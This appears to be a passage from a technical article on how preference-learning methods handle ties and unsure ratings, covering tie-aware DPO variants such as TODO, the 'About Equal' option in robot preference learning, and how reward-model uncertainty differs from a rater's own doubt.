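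Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made both translations and summaries worse. Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie, so it treated the version with the marginally higher score as a normal winner. With either tie model, performance returned to about the level of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the trained model drifted less from its starting point. A developer who drops ties would therefore lose little translation quality. The comparison did not test a soft label of 0.5.

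The tie models were clearly better at recognising ties. On unseen translations, with β at 0.1, the Rao-Kupper rule identified 33% of tied pairs when it used rewards from a model trained only on clear pairs. With rewards from a model also trained on ties, using the matching loss, it identified 72%, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. The model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability near 0 or near 1, so dropping close pairs during training evidently doesn't prevent extreme probabilities for such pairs later.

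#### TODO and the only human ties

Guo and colleagues also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO and called the result TODO, for "tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization". They set α to 0.5, which implies that equal answers tie about 24% of the time. They compared several methods on Mistral-7B, using data that included the Chatbot Arena votes. KTO and SimPO are other ways to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

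| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena votes, no ties | Arena votes, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| KTO | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| SimPO | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

TODO was slightly less accurate with GPT-4's ties than without them, and SimPO without ties gave the best result. With human ties, TODO improved by 1.7 points and gave the best result on the votes. That result is the most relevant in the table, but it exceeds ordinary DPO without ties by only one point. On a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size Guo and colleagues describe for UltraFeedback, one point is 15 pairs.

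Other tests of TODO suggest that much of its advantage doesn't come from ties. Averaged over six general benchmarks, Mistral-7B scored 66.2 with DPO and 71.0 with TODO when the data contained no ties. With 20% ties, the scores were 70.8 and 71.2. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a fixed margin, so the margin must account for the 4.8-point difference in that case.

Even the human ties may rarely come from people who couldn't decide, since Tang and colleagues found that arena draws were most common on easy questions.

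### "About Equal" in robotics

Robotics researchers have offered a similar option for years. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) wanted a robot to learn a person's preferences from as few comparisons as possible. The person watches two possible movements and either picks the better one or answers "About Equal". They modeled that answer using the Rao-Kupper formula with a threshold of 1, which gives "About Equal" a 46% probability when the person values both movements equally.

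In simulations with 100 artificial users on each of four tasks, adding an "About Equal" option led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning. Some of the benefit might have come from avoiding wrong answers, so Bıyık and colleagues also ran a version that ignored every "About Equal" answer. Learning was slower on three of the four tasks, which means those answers carried useful information. The option still helped when each user had a different threshold for choosing it and the robot didn't know the thresholds. But the artificial users followed the same formula the robot used to interpret their answers, and none of them could feel conflicted about a choice.

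The study with real people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, used forced choices only. It therefore can't show how people use an "About Equal" button. It compared two ways of choosing questions. An older method looks for the comparison that should rule out the most hypotheses about what the person wants. If the robot is trying to learn a preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres a second, it might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which splits the possibilities neatly but which hardly anyone can answer. The newer method maximises

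(uncertainty about the person's answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wants)

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. If the two movements are identical, both answers are equally likely whatever the person wants, so both terms are 1 bit and the question provides no information. If the movements divide possible users into two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the question provides 1 bit of information.

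Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. Participants found the newer method's questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. So some unsureness comes from poorly chosen pairs, and a developer can avoid it without adding a button.

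### The model's own uncertainty

Developers commonly estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several models on the same data, for example in different random orders, and comparing their scores. A wide spread means that the data don't determine how far apart the two responses' scores should be. This helps developers decide which pairs to label next, but it can't replace unsure answers because it doesn't measure a rater's doubt.

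A reward model's uncertainty about the gap between two answers is different from the raters' own uncertainty. With n labels, of which a share p favour answer A, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). If the labels split evenly, it is 0.2 after 100 labels and 0.02 after 10,000. The model's uncertainty about the gap nearly disappears, even though every rater may be as unsure as before. Conversely, reward models trained on nothing about medicine may disagree widely about two answers on drug doses that any pharmacist could easily rank.

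Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. A rater's unsureness is different from both. For example, a rater might always pick the longer of two cover letters but feel unsure every time. With enough of that rater's choices as training data, a reward model has neither kind of uncertainty about the next one.

A small average gap is no better as a substitute. Liu, Ge and Zhu use the results of ten reward models trained on Anthropic's data to argue that many of its pairs are really ties. In one convincing example, a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of programme they want. The ten models' average gap is 0.003. But the average gap is also zero for two answers about *Oliver Twist*, one a list of the book's themes and the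 other a rambling paragraph about homelessness. Many readers would firmly prefer one of those answers to the other.

Zhang, Dao and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty in separate terms. The person's stated confidence sets the noise s, and the statistical model calculates its uncertainty about the utilities from the comparisons so far. When the system picks the next pair, it can use the uncertainty about the utilities, but it has to assume a typical level of noise because the person hasn't answered yet.
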